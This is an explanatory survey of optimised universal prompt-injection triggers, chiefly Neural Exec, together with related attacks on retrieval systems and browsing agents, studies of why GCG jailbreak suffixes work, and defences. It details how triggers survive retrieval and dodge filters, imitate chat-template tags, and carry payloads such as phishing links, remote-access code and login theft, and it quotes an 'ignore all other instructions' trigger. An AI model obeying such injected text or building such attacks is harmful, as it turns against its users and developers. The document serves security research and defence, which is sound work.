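The payloads come from the instructions used to train Alpaca, an early open chat model. There are about 50,000 of these instructions, ranging from simple questions to programming tasks. Earlier studies of prompt injection had used two to five hand-picked payloads. Pasquini and colleagues removed instructions that a model can answer in fewer than 150 characters, because they expected such short answers to be of little use in the search for a trigger. If a payload is a yes-or-no question, for example, a trigger that happens to make "yes" likely would look successful even if it didn't make the model follow the payload.

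Each round of the search draws a new batch of prompts and payloads, computes the gradient over the whole batch, and tests the candidate swaps on it. In their 2023 search for universal suffixes, Zou and colleagues instead started with one request and added others as the suffix succeeded. Pasquini and colleagues also replace several tokens at a time in the early rounds, when almost any trigger is easy to improve, and gradually reduce this to one. They track the loss on a separate set of 100 prompts and payloads and stop when it no longer falls, usually after a couple of hundred rounds.

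The search therefore covers only a small fraction of the possible pairs. A swap that helps only because of one batch's quirks is likely to do worse on the next, so the swaps that last are mostly those that help in general. Once the search is done, the attacker can replace the payload by editing its text, without running the search again.

The variety is limited, though. The payloads are ordinary requests, mostly about a sentence long, and the templates cover a handful of common tasks. Pasquini and colleagues kept their test examples separate from those used in the search, but generated both the same way. Success on the test set shows that a trigger works with new combinations of the same kinds of parts. It's weaker evidence that the trigger would work in an application whose prompt looks very different, such as one with pages of detailed rules from its developer.

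### Getting through retrieval

A trigger works only if its payload reaches the prompt, and retrieval-augmented generation passes only a few chunks of text to the model. Pasquini and colleagues added three properties to help a payload get through retrieval.

They call the first one inlining: the whole attack fits on one line. The line breaks in many handwritten triggers help make the model treat the document as finished, but chunking software tends to cut there, which can separate the trigger from its payload. Other software removes line breaks while cleaning up the text. Pasquini and colleagues remove the line-break token from the list of possible replacements, so the search has to find another way to mark the boundary.

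The second property, inline invariant composition, is the trigger's ability to work anywhere inside other text. An attacker who wants to reach people asking about investments can surround the payload with a passage on investment strategies, so that the chunk looks relevant to their questions. But ordinary text on both sides could weaken the trigger by making the payload look like one more sentence in the passage. During the search, Pasquini and colleagues put the payload and trigger at a random position in a randomly chosen guide-text. They switch guide-texts from round to round, but the search never alters the wording of a guide-text. *Rotten Apples* adds that ordinary text around the payload also gives it a better chance of passing software that checks which language a text is in, and makes a person looking through the page less likely to notice the attack.

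The third property concerns the vector that the embedding model computes for each chunk. A passage about investments with a string of nonsense in the middle may no longer have a vector close to that of a question about investments, and then the software won't select it. Pasquini and colleagues want the vector to move as little as possible:

d( E(g ← Υ(α)), E(g) ) ≤ ε

Here E is the embedding model, d is a distance between two vectors, and ε is a small number. The paper calls this semantic-oblivious injection. To encourage it, the search adds the average distance over the batch to each candidate's loss when choosing the next trigger. Suppose candidate A has a loss of 1.50 and moves the vector by 0.20, while candidate B has a loss of 1.60 and moves it by 0.04. The totals are 1.70 and 1.64, so the search chooses B, even though A is slightly better at making the model obey.

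This step needs only the embedding model's outputs, not its weights, so an attacker could use a model sold as an online service. They would still have to guess which model the application uses. Pasquini and colleagues picked a popular open model that many retrieval systems use by default. The payload's own meaning also shifts the vector, which limits what the trigger can achieve here. The attacker can reduce that shift with a longer guide-text, as long as the whole passage fits in one chunk.

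Pasquini and colleagues give the dot product as their distance, but a dot product rises as vectors of equal length become more alike. The search must reverse its sign somewhere, or it would favour triggers that change the meaning most. The published description is unclear on this point.

### Tokens the search may not use

Pasquini and colleagues also limited triggers to tokens made of printable ASCII characters (the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation marks), because some applications remove anything more unusual. This rules out control characters such as the carriage return, which the search had used when it was allowed. They excluded the carriage return because not every application lets a user enter it and a developer can easily filter it.

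They also banned the exact tags of the model's chat template. An attacker could make the payload look like a real request by putting the tag that opens a user's instruction directly before it, but this trick is obvious, and a sensible developer would remove such tags from outside text. Without the ban, the search might have produced triggers that rely on this trick and that any basic filter would defeat. The ban covers only exact copies, so the search could still build strings that resemble the tags.

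Each of these restrictions rules out triggers that might have worked better. They are based on a guess about what the application's software will filter or break up. Pasquini and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows that an application doesn't clean its input can drop the restrictions and get a stronger trigger.

The attacker can start the search from random tokens or from a handwritten trigger, which the search then rewrites token by token. A trigger that started as handwritten text keeps some of its original structure, so it is easier to read, but the search covers a narrower range of possible strings.

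### Fixing the answer instead of the model's task

Another group published a universal attack in the same month. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, also adapted GCG and also assumed that the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. They begin with the response that the attacker wants to see, and minimise

Σ_n Σ_m J( LM(I_n ⊕ D_m ⊕ S), R_{n,m} )

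I_n is one of several user instructions, D_m is one of several documents, S is the injected text, and ⊕ joins them. J measures how far the output of the model LM is from the chosen response R_{n,m}. The two sums make S work for different instructions and documents, as the averages over prompts and guide-texts do in Neural Exec. There is no sum over payloads, because S has no separate place for a payload. The search optimises all 150 tokens of S together to produce one particular response.

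Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of response. A static response, such as a false warning to install an update, is the same whatever the user asked. A semi-dynamic response opens with the attacker's fixed message and then answers the user. A dynamic response works the message into a reply about the user's request, for instance by claiming that the request can't go ahead until the user sends private information. The last two kinds still address the user's task at least partly, whereas Neural Exec is designed to replace it completely. Users may be less suspicious of a false message if the answer they expected follows it.

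To speed up the search, Liu and colleagues added momentum, so each round adds a share of the previous round's gradient to the new one. They tested the result on Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters, using seven tasks with 200 examples each and 15 attacker goals. The search used only five examples. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's message appeared in the output. The success rate was 81% for static responses, 37% for semi-dynamic ones and 39% for dynamic ones. Plain GCG reached 79%, 21% and 34%, so momentum helped most with semi-dynamic responses. The static rate was only 36% on summarisation, a task whose instruction they had left out of the search.

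Their handwritten attacks scored zero on every task. The goals included phishing messages and destructive computer commands, whereas earlier tests had mostly asked the model to switch to another harmless task. The handwritten injections may therefore have failed because the model refused to write such things, rather than because it stuck to the user's request. An optimised string is tuned to make the model produce the harmful words, so it has to both get past the refusal and displace the original task. A Neural Exec search doesn't try to get past refusals, because its target for a refused payload is a refusal.

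An attacker with 15 messages to send needs 15 searches with Liu and colleagues' method, but one trigger and 15 edits with Neural Exec. Choudhary and colleagues credit Liu and colleagues with a trigger that can go in front of any injected prompt, but the 2024 formula doesn't support this.

Researchers have since used "universal" for several meanings between these two. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack via HTML Accessibility Tree* (2025) searches for a trigger that produces one exact output across many web pages and browsing goals. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks hidden in long documents, includes a reusable string that connects the legitimate text to the injected prompt. The string works with different wordings of that prompt, as long as the attacker's task stays the same.

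| Work | Fixed during the search | Free to change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The response, or a pattern for it | The user's instruction, the document |
| *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack via HTML Accessibility Tree* | The exact output | The web page, the browsing goal |
| *LongPIBench*, reusable string | The attacker's task | The wording of the injected prompt, the document |
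| Pasquini and colleagues | Only the model | The payload, the prompt, the surrounding text |

All four keep the model fixed. Reuse can also lower the success rate, since a search that has to satisfy many cases can't exploit the details of one. *LongPIBench* compares the two approaches on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Strings computed separately for each document succeeded 81% of the time in email summaries and 92% in code review, while the reusable string succeeded 71% and 87% of the time. In reviews of papers and screening of CVs, both succeeded every time. But those two tasks were easy, since adding the attacker's instruction to the document without a trigger also succeeded every time.

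## 2024: what Neural Exec triggers achieved in tests and what they look like

Pasquini and colleagues tested Neural Exec on four chat models that were among the best openly available in 2024. On average, the models carried out the payload in 91% of test cases, and each trigger was at least twice as successful as the best handwritten one. The 17th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec 2024) accepted the paper after peer review and chose it for one of four spotlight talks. Several results, including those on transfer, are in appendices, which the workshop didn't require reviewers to read.

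### The main test

The four models were Meta's Llama-3-8B, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, and OpenChat 3.5. Three have 7 or 8 billion parameters, while Mixtral-8x7B combines eight smaller models and has 47 billion. For each model, Pasquini and colleagues generated a trigger from a random start, with 15 tokens before the payload and 5 after it. They chose this shape because handwritten triggers usually have a long opening and a short ending or none.

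The researchers tried each trigger on 100 combinations of prompt and payload that the search had not used. They put the attack straight into the prompt, as if it had already passed through retrieval. For comparison, they ran the same test with 12 handwritten triggers from earlier research and blog posts. The handwritten triggers had the advantage of keeping their line breaks, which Neural Exec triggers must do without, but only the Neural Exec triggers had been tuned to the model they attacked.

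A test case counts as a success if the model's output is a suitable response to the payload. In a perfect execution, the payload completely replaces the application's task, as the definition of Neural Exec requires. In a partial execution, which also counts as a success, the model does both tasks. In one example, the application's task was to document some code and the payload was a request for five famous paintings. OpenChat 3.5 described paintings, beginning with the Mona Lisa, and then documented the code.

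### What the 91% covers

Pasquini and colleagues chart the trigger's success rate on each model without printing the values, and their text gives only some of them. The rate on Llama-3-8B was about 95%, so the other three models must have averaged about 90%. The Neural Exec trigger always succeeded at least twice as often as any handwritten one, so no handwritten trigger can have worked more than half the time on any model. Handwritten triggers did worst on OpenChat 3.5, where the reported gain was 500%. This probably means that Neural Exec's rate was five times as high, because the paper describes its smallest gain both as "twice" and as 200%. If so, the best handwritten trigger succeeded at most 20% of the time on OpenChat 3.5.

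The chart also divides the successes into perfect and partial executions, but again gives no figures. Since the 91% includes both, it is an upper limit on how often the triggers completely replaced the original task.

With 100 test cases per model, small differences between models could be due to chance. A measured rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 83% to 94%, so Llama-3-8B may not really have been more vulnerable than the others. The gap between Neural Exec and the handwritten triggers is much too large to be due to chance.

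An earlier version of the paper gives an average of 87.5%. In that version, Pasquini and colleagues could not find a satisfactory 20-token trigger for OpenChat 3.5, so they used a 40-token one. In the later version, 20 tokens were enough. They don't explain the change, but it suggests that a search's result can depend a good deal on its settings or random start.

The figures also depend on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, which judged the outputs. Pasquini and colleagues gave it the payload and the output, and asked whether the output satisfied the payload: yes, no or partially. They wrote the judge's prompt by hand and checked it on 20 examples as they worked, but they don't report how often the judge was wrong. Even a judge that gets all 20 right could have a true error rate as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Mixtral-8x7B was also one of the four targets, so it judged its own outputs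 in a quarter of the tests. These weaknesses affect the 91% figure more than the comparison with handwritten triggers, because the same judge scored both kinds of trigger.

Each model answered every prompt once, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Many applications instead choose tokens partly at random, so the 91% is the share of test cases where the model's top choices led to the payload, not the chance that any single attempt succeeds. Suppose a model given the trigger has a 55% chance of starting on the payload and a 45% chance of starting on the summary. With greedy decoding, it always starts on the payload, which counts as a success, but in an application that samples according to these probabilities, the attack would fail almost half the time. With the percentages reversed, the test result would be a failure, although the attack would still work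 on nearly half of all attempts in that application.

The payloads were mostly harmless requests, so the result doesn't show how often a trigger would work with a payload that the model normally refuses. The paper does include some harmful payloads, but only as single examples without success rates. In one, an application asks Mistral-7B to translate a passage about the mandolin into French, and the model instead urges the user to log in to their bank through the attacker's link. In another, a model that should optimise a program returns it with extra code that would give an outsider remote access to the computer.

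Pasquini and colleagues also didn't filter the models' inputs or outputs, or test a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. The 91% rate is for small, undefended models that their developers have long since replaced. RSAC later attacked Apple's on-device model to find out whether such triggers also work against a protected system.

### How often the attack reaches the model

The main test assumed that the payload and trigger were already in the prompt. Pasquini and colleagues measured separately how often they would get there through retrieval. They simulated an application that answers questions from a collection of text, and each run had four steps:

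1. Take a question from SQuAD 2.0 and the paragraph that goes with it.
2. Insert the payload and trigger at a random position in that paragraph, which serves as the guide-text.
3. Mix the result with k unrelated paragraphs.
4. Split everything into chunks, select the k chunks closest to the question, and check whether the complete payload and trigger are among them.

They repeated this 500 times for each trigger and setting, with chunks of 300 to 900 characters and k from 2 to 5. At 500 characters, which they call the usual default, about 80% of the insertions survived.

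An insertion could fail if the chunking software cuts it in two, which is more likely when chunks are small. If the software cuts text at fixed intervals, it will split a 150-character insertion about 50% of the time with 300-character chunks, 30% with 500 and 17% with 900. Real chunking software cuts at paragraph or sentence breaks when possible, so these figures only illustrate the trend.

The insertion could also stay in one piece but be in a chunk that the software did not select. This happened when a cut separated the insertion from its guide-text, or when the insertion changed the meaning of the passage too much. Small chunks make this worse too, because they hold less guide-text. A 150-character insertion leaves room for 350 characters of guide-text in a 500-character chunk, but only 150 in a 300-character chunk. Triggers optimised to leave the passage's vector nearly unchanged survived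 more often, especially when the chunks were small or the software selected only a few of them.

Handwritten triggers did much worse. In the earlier version of the paper, Pasquini and colleagues ran a similar test with k set to 6 and the default settings of a popular software library. The Neural Exec trigger survived 79% of the time and the best handwritten one 7%. Most of this gap comes from the line breaks in the handwritten trigger. An attacker could remove them, but the trigger might then be less effective once it reached the model.

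The conditions of the test also favoured the attacker. The guide-text was the paragraph that went with the question, while the other paragraphs were about something else. On the web, the attacker's page would compete with other pages on the same subject. The test also used the same embedding model as the search for the triggers, which a real attacker can't count on.

The 80% measures only how often insertions survive retrieval, since no language model read the selected chunks in this test. Multiplying it by 91% gives 73%, which estimates the success rate of the whole attack only if the insertions that survive retrieval work as well as those in the main test. They may not, because retrieval favours short insertions, for example, and a model may follow short payloads more or less readily than long ones. Pasquini and colleagues did not measure both steps together over a large set of cases.

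### The HuggingChat demonstration

The researchers did try the complete attack on HuggingChat, a public service where people can chat with a choice of open models. When a user turned on web search, the model wrote search queries based on the user's message, and the service sent them to Google. The service then used retrieval-augmented generation to pick passages from the top pages and add them to the prompt.

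Pasquini and colleagues placed a payload and a trigger, both hidden from visitors, on Dario Pasquini's personal web page. To limit disruption to the service, they used a harmless payload, an instruction to convince the user that Pasquini didn't exist and that they should look for Spiderman instead. The guide-text was a short sentence describing him as a famous scientist. They then asked HuggingChat who Dario Pasquini was. It retrieved the page along with several others, and Mixtral-8x7B, the default model, followed the payload.

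They write that the same insertion also worked on "all the other 4" models on HuggingChat, but they link to only four conversations in total, one each with Mixtral-8x7B, Llama 2 70B, Mistral-7B and OpenChat 3.5.

The demonstration shows that the attack could get through every stage of a working application that the attack's inventors didn't control. It involved only one page, one payload and one question, so it doesn't provide a success rate. The question also favored the attacker, because it named the person whose page contained the trigger.

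### Using a trigger on other models

A trigger from a random start usually works well only on the model used to find it. When Pasquini and colleagues tried the one for OpenChat 3.5 on the other three models, it did worse than the best handwritten trigger on two of them.

Triggers transferred better to other models when the search started from a handwritten trigger instead of a random start. The handwritten trigger, which Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro published in 2022, tells the model to ignore all other instructions. It had performed best on average among the 12 handwritten triggers. The search replaced many of its tokens but kept the idea of setting the current question aside. The resulting triggers were slightly less successful on the target model than those from a random start. On the other three open models, the trigger optimized for OpenChat 3.5 beat the handwritten triggers by 170%,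 which could mean either 1.7 or 2.7 times their success rate.

Both comparisons use triggers made for a single model, so they are weak evidence about transfer in general. GPT-4 was harder to attack than the open models. In the earlier version of the paper, Pasquini and colleagues report that it resisted both handwritten and Neural Exec triggers, and that even triggers with a handwritten start showed no sign of transferring to it.

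Triggers transferred more reliably from a model to its fine-tuned versions, which developers make by training the model further for a particular task or language. Pasquini and colleagues tried the Mistral-7B trigger on five popular models fine-tuned from it. The trigger's success varied, but it always did better than the best handwritten trigger. Three of the five models came from the same publisher, so the sample is less varied than it seems. The result still matters for companies that fine-tune an open model and keep their version private, because an attacker can compute a trigger on the public original without access to the company's weights.

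### What the triggers have in common

A typical trigger looks to a human reader like a jumble of unrelated words, word fragments and punctuation, but Pasquini and colleagues found two recurring patterns.

The more prominent one is fragments of computer code. Programmers mark comments, notes that the computer skips, with one symbol at the beginning and another at the end. Many triggers have the closing symbol near their start and the opening symbol at their very end. Brackets follow the same pattern, with closing brackets near the start, often followed by a semicolon, and opening brackets at the end. Some triggers also include keywords that end a block of code in certain programming languages.

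Pasquini and colleagues suggest that the closing symbols lead the model to treat everything before the payload as finished, like a compressed form of "ignore the previous instructions". The opening symbols would then lead it to treat whatever follows the payload as a new and less important context. They argue that this works because language models learn from a mixture of code and prose, and so don't fully separate the two. They based this interpretation on what the strings look like, and didn't test it by removing the code fragments from a trigger and measuring the effect.

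The second pattern is imitation of the tags in a model's chat template. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B use a tag to mark the start of an instruction. The search was not allowed to use that exact tag, but every trigger it produced for these two models contained something similar, often next to the payload. Some had the tag's letters without its brackets, and others had the letters joined to another word or followed by extra characters. OpenChat 3.5 labels the user's messages with a short heading, and the search produced a shortened form of it. A filter that removes only exact copies of the tags would miss these versions.

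### A better handwritten trigger

Pasquini and colleagues used these patterns to write a new trigger by hand. It starts with closing punctuation from computer code, continues with a plain English instruction to ignore the question above, and ends with opening punctuation after the payload. They adapted the instruction from a trigger the search had produced for OpenChat 3.5.

The new trigger did better than the earlier handwritten ones on all four open models and on GPT-4, where its success rate was about five times theirs. The earlier triggers rarely worked on GPT-4, so the new one's success rate may still have been low. If theirs was 2%, for example, the new one's would be 10%. Pasquini and colleagues claim only "some level of transferability".

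A second version added an imitation of the Mistral tag. On Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, it performed about as well as the triggers from the search. The tag was the only addition, so comparing the two versions gives fairly direct evidence that imitating tags helps. It's harder to say why the first version beat the older triggers, because it differs from them in both punctuation and wording.

These results mean that keeping a model's weights secret gives less protection. Someone with access to an open model can run the search and describe the patterns it finds, and other people can then use those patterns to write triggers for closed models. On GPT-4, triggers written this way worked better than an optimised trigger copied directly.

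### Why a list of known triggers is not enough

A blocklist is a list of forbidden strings that a filter looks for in incoming text. It works if attackers reuse the same strings or predictable variants. Many handwritten triggers resemble each other because they are mostly slight rewordings of the same message.

Neural Exec triggers that work equally well can have few tokens in common. Pasquini and colleagues show four triggers for Mistral-7B with the same average success rate. Two of them have the same shape and come from the same search procedure, run with different random seeds. The seed determines the search's random choices, including its starting tokens. These two triggers share about 5% of their tokens. The other two have different shapes, one with most of its tokens after the payload and one with 40 tokens in total.

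After a defender adds a trigger to the blocklist, the attacker can change the seed and run the search again. The new trigger will probably have little in common with the old one, and the defender can't list it before seeing it. Banning individual tokens wouldn't help much either, since many of them are ordinary words and punctuation that appear in legitimate documents.

Four examples can't show how many effective triggers exist, and Pasquini and colleagues call for more research on this. But even if there are fairly few, a blocklist fails as long as the attacker can find new triggers faster than the defender can collect them.

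The patterns in the triggers are more useful for defense than the exact strings. The two Mistral-7B triggers share almost no tokens, but both contain an imitation of the instruction tag. Pasquini and colleagues recommend that applications remove anything resembling a template tag from outside text, not just exact copies. They also recommend that developers of new models represent each tag as a single special token, which would make tags easier to filter out and might make imitations less effective.

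Fragments of code within ordinary prose are another warning sign, though a less useful one when an application handles programs or web pages, where code is normal. A filter could check whether the code is well formed, since triggers tend to contain closing brackets without matching opening ones. But an attacker could write guide-text that opens those brackets first, so the whole passage looks like valid code.

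Starting the search from a handwritten trigger improves transfer, but some of the familiar wording remains and makes the resulting trigger easier to detect.

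## 2024 to 2026: why gibberish triggers work and how far they transfer

Pasquini and colleagues judged from how their triggers looked that stray brackets and imitation tags close off the developer's task. Other researchers have since switched off parts of a model's computation to see when an attack stops working. Most studied GCG's jailbreak suffixes rather than injection triggers, and it isn't clear how many of their findings apply to both.

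### Gibberish as a stand-in for meaningful text

One early proposal was that triggers have meaning for the model even though they look like gibberish to people. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) measured distances between embeddings for triggers that lead a model to produce racist text. With reasonable settings, a trigger was closest to the racist sentences the search had targeted and to others with a similar meaning. The model may therefore continue as if it had just read such a sentence. This could also explain why longer triggers work better, since more tokens can encode more of the target's meaning.

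The idea suits an attack with a single kind of target. It's harder to apply to Neural Exec, whose target answers are too varied for one short string to resemble. If a Neural Exec trigger stands in for any meaningful text, that text would have to be something like "the real instruction starts here". The 2023 paper came out before Neural Exec and doesn't cover this case.

### Cutting the path from suffix to answer

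In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) traced how a suffix affects the answer. They computed 1,200 GCG suffixes for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They optimized each suffix on one harmful request, then tested it on 741 requests. They define a suffix's universality as the share of these requests on which it works. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

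In a chat model, the template adds a few tokens after the user's message to mark where the answer begins. Information can pass from one token to another only through attention, which adds weighted contributions from earlier tokens to a token's internal representation. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked only the attention from the suffix to those template tokens. The model then consistently refused. Blocking the suffix's other paths, such as the one to the opening words of the answer, stopped the attack only occasionally.

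The suffix does more than get the model to begin with "Sure" and continue from there. When the researchers wrote that opening into the answer themselves, blocking the same path still turned more than 60% of the successes into failures for most suffixes. They also ran the reverse experiment, replacing the attention outputs at the template tokens in failed attacks with those from a successful attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

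To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes at the last template token, they used a dominance score:

D = ⟨ c, Y ⟩ / ‖Y‖²

Y is the total attention output at that token in one layer, c is the part of it that comes from the suffix, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. The scores for all parts of the prompt add up to 1. As a toy example, suppose Y has only two numbers, and the suffix contributes (3, 0), the harmful request (0, 1) and the rest of the prompt (1, 0). Then Y is (4, 1) and ‖Y‖² is 17, so the suffix scores 12/17, or 0.71, and the request scores 1/17, or 0.06.

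In the real model, GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including random characters, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks, and the harmful request's contribution almost disappeared. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking, and it was stronger in more universal suffixes. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between hijacking strength and universality was 0.55 in the layer they used for the comparison. The pattern also held among failed attacks, so it isn't just a by-product of success.

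A correlation of 0.55 explains only about 30% of the variation in the rankings. The researchers got better evidence that hijacking helps make a suffix universal by changing the search to reward suffixes for drawing attention from the template tokens. The average universality of suffixes computed for a single request then rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2 and from 2% to 9% on Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters. On the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, it rose only from 35% to 39%.

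### Suppressing the effect

The same finding led to a defence that needs no further training. As the model answers, the software takes the contributions from the user's text to the last template tokens and shrinks the 1% with the highest attention to a tenth of their size. This works without identifying which tokens belong to a suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the defence on 1,500 attack prompts per model, about 60% of which worked without it. They also ran MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, to see whether the defence made the models less accurate.

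| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 60.0% | 9.3% | 56.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 60.0% | 16.3% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 60.0% | 23.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |

Scores on a second test, of answers to ordinary requests, fell by up to 2.2 percentage points. Ben-Tov and colleagues write that the defence cut attack success by a factor of up to ten, but for these three models the factor was between 2.5 and 6.4. The suffixes also came from searches on unprotected models. An attacker who knew about the defence could search with the defence switched on, and might find suffixes that spread their influence over more of the contributions.

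### Pushing the model away from refusal

Another explanation concerns where a suffix moves the model's internal state. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues described a "refusal direction" inside chat models. To find it, researchers record a model's activations, the numbers it computes at a given layer, for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. They then subtract one average from the other:

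v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Adding v to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes refusals of harmful ones less likely. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used v to study why a suffix computed for one request often works on others. They define the push of a suffix as

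push = ⟨a, v⟩ − ⟨a′, v⟩

where a is the activation for the request alone and a′ the activation for the request with the suffix. Suppose a model refuses whenever the product with v is above 2. Request A starts at 8 and request B at 5, and a suffix has a push of 4 on both. A falls to 4, so the model still refuses it, while B falls to 1 and gets an answer.

Ball and colleagues computed 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models, with 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. The results broadly match the toy example. Suffixes with a stronger push transferred to more requests, and requests that started out less aligned with v were easier to break. Movement at right angles to v mattered less, and its effect depended on the model.

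Similarity in meaning between two requests was a poor predictor of whether a suffix computed for one would work on the other. Across 990,000 combinations per model, it explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success. Some suffixes failed on the request they were computed for but worked on others.

This account is compatible with hijacking. If the suffix outweighs the harmful request at the tokens just before the answer, the signal that normally leads to a refusal is also weaker there.

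### What carries over to prompt injection

The refusal direction can explain little about an ordinary injection, because the model would not normally refuse the payload anyway. Hijacking is a more plausible explanation, but injection triggers differ from jailbreak suffixes in two ways. A jailbreak suffix comes at the end of the user's message, right next to the template tokens where its effect is concentrated, whereas a Neural Exec trigger usually sits inside a document with more text after it. A jailbreak suffix can also suppress the whole request at those tokens, while an injection trigger must suppress the developer's task without suppressing the payload. Ben-Tov and colleagues studied only GCG jailbreaks and left other attacks to future work. Their blocking experiment could be repeated on injection triggers to test this directly. If the payload still runs after the path from the trigger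 to the last template tokens is cut, injection triggers must work by another route.

A simpler explanation is that the trigger makes the payload resemble a genuine instruction. Pasquini and colleagues' tests of imitation tags and Ye and colleagues' work on writing style both suggest this, but neither group measured what an optimised trigger does inside a model.

### Which models resist transferred triggers

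Zou and colleagues' 2023 results led many people to believe that a suffix computed on one model would work on most others. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this on 13 open models. They used GCG to recompute triggers on the combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models that had given the best results in 2023, running each search three times. For every target model, they subtracted the rate of harmful answers without the trigger from the rate with it, so a model that complies with 20% of requests without the trigger and 30% with it scores 10 points.

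Some triggers transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. The average increase was zero on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma and Llama 2 Chat, and on Starling-7B-β. These three families were the only ones in the test whose developers had used preference optimisation for safety. This method trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers, using techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The other models had learned mainly by imitating examples of good answers. OpenChat 3.5 was an exception, because it resisted the triggers without preference optimisation for safety.

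Computing triggers directly on the resistant models didn't solve the problem. Triggers for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. Three triggers computed on the larger version raised its own rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 points.

A model's behaviour on ordinary harmful requests was a poor guide to its resistance to triggers. Meade and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 to imitate the answers of Llama 2 Chat, including its refusals. On five sets of harmful requests, the imitation gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time, and Llama 2 Chat never did. GCG found effective triggers for the imitation within the first few rounds but made slow progress on Llama 2 Chat. Both models started from the same base, so this comparison isolates the effect of training better than comparisons between unrelated families do.

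### Reconciling the claims about transfer

Meade and colleagues say that their findings don't contradict the 2023 results. They reproduced some of those results, including transfer to GPT-3.5, and saw little transfer to GPT-4. The later version of their paper has a more neutral title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

The 2023 success rates ranged from very high on GPT-3.5 to almost zero on Claude 2, and Vicuna's link to ChatGPT may explain part of the GPT-3.5 result. Biswas and colleagues report that their own universal suffixes also transfer to GPT-3.5, but since GPT-3.5 was an easy target, this is weak evidence about transfer to harder ones.

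Reported success rates also depend on how attempts are counted. Zou and colleagues counted a request to a commercial model as a success if any of several suffixes worked, while Meade and colleagues averaged over three triggers. If each of three triggers works on 20% of requests, independently of the others, the average is 20%, but at least one of them works on 49%. The 49% figure matters for an attacker who can keep trying, and the 20% figure for one who plants a single string in a web page.

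Part of the resistance that Meade and colleagues observed may be due to the limits of their search rather than the robustness of the models. They stopped each search after 24 hours, and many searches on preference-trained models hadn't produced a single harmful answer by then. By contrast, Zou and colleagues had reported an 84% success rate for a universal suffix on Llama 2 Chat, though the two groups used different requests and judged answers differently. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that standard tests of defences have been slow to adopt search methods stronger than GCG, which can make defences look more secure than they are. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable triggers, not that such triggers can't exist.

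How hard the target model is to jailbreak also seems to matter more than how similar it is to the model the trigger was computed on. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes computed on Llama 3.2, the harder of their two models to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. This is consistent with Meade and colleagues' finding that triggers from many sources worked on weakly trained models, but almost none worked on Llama 2 Chat.

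All of these experiments are about getting past refusals. Neural Exec triggers with a random start also transferred poorly, but preference training may not be the reason. In Meade's experiments it made refusals harder to bypass, and a harmless-looking payload doesn't cause a refusal.

### One trigger for many web pages

*Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (Johnson, Pham and Le, 2025) applies universal triggers to a browsing agent, a program in which a language model operates a web browser for the user. At each step, the software gives Llama 3.1 the user's goal, a list of allowed actions and the accessibility tree, a simplified text version of the page. The model replies with an action such as a click, and the software carries it out. An attacker who controls some of the page's text can put a trigger there.

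The search used GCG on many example prompts, but placed the trigger in the middle of each prompt instead of at the end. It targeted one fixed action, so a new action needs a new trigger.

In one experiment, Johnson and colleagues kept the page the same and varied the user's goal. For each of five real websites, they computed a trigger over 25 goals and tested it on 200. The target actions included clicking an advertisement and closing the tab. The success rate was at least 83% on every site.

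In another test, the goal stayed the same and the page varied. The attacker wanted the agent to send the user's login details to an outside party, and placed the trigger in a box that a malicious browser extension might add to login pages. The researchers computed one trigger using eight login pages and tried it on eleven others. The agent leaked both the username and the password on three of the eleven, and at least one of the two on six (55%). With so few pages, the true rate for leaking at least one could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%.

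The trigger may have generalised less well here because a new page changes most of the prompt, while a new goal changes only a sentence or so. It was also trained on only eight examples.

These figures also suggest that resistance to jailbreak suffixes offers little protection against injected actions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the GCG jailbreak suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues computed for single requests worked on about 2% of harmful requests on average, while triggers for browser actions worked at least 83% of the time. The comparison is rough, since the browser triggers were tuned on 25 examples instead of one. But the agent is supposed to click things, so its safety training doesn't teach it to refuse clicks.

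Failures had two main causes. Some goals, such as following a company on Twitter, had only one obvious action, and the model took that action instead of the attacker's. In other cases, the model began by reasoning about the goal, as its prompt encouraged, and never produced the expected action. Johnson and colleagues also tried their triggers on Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, without success.

### Triggers for agents that work in many rounds

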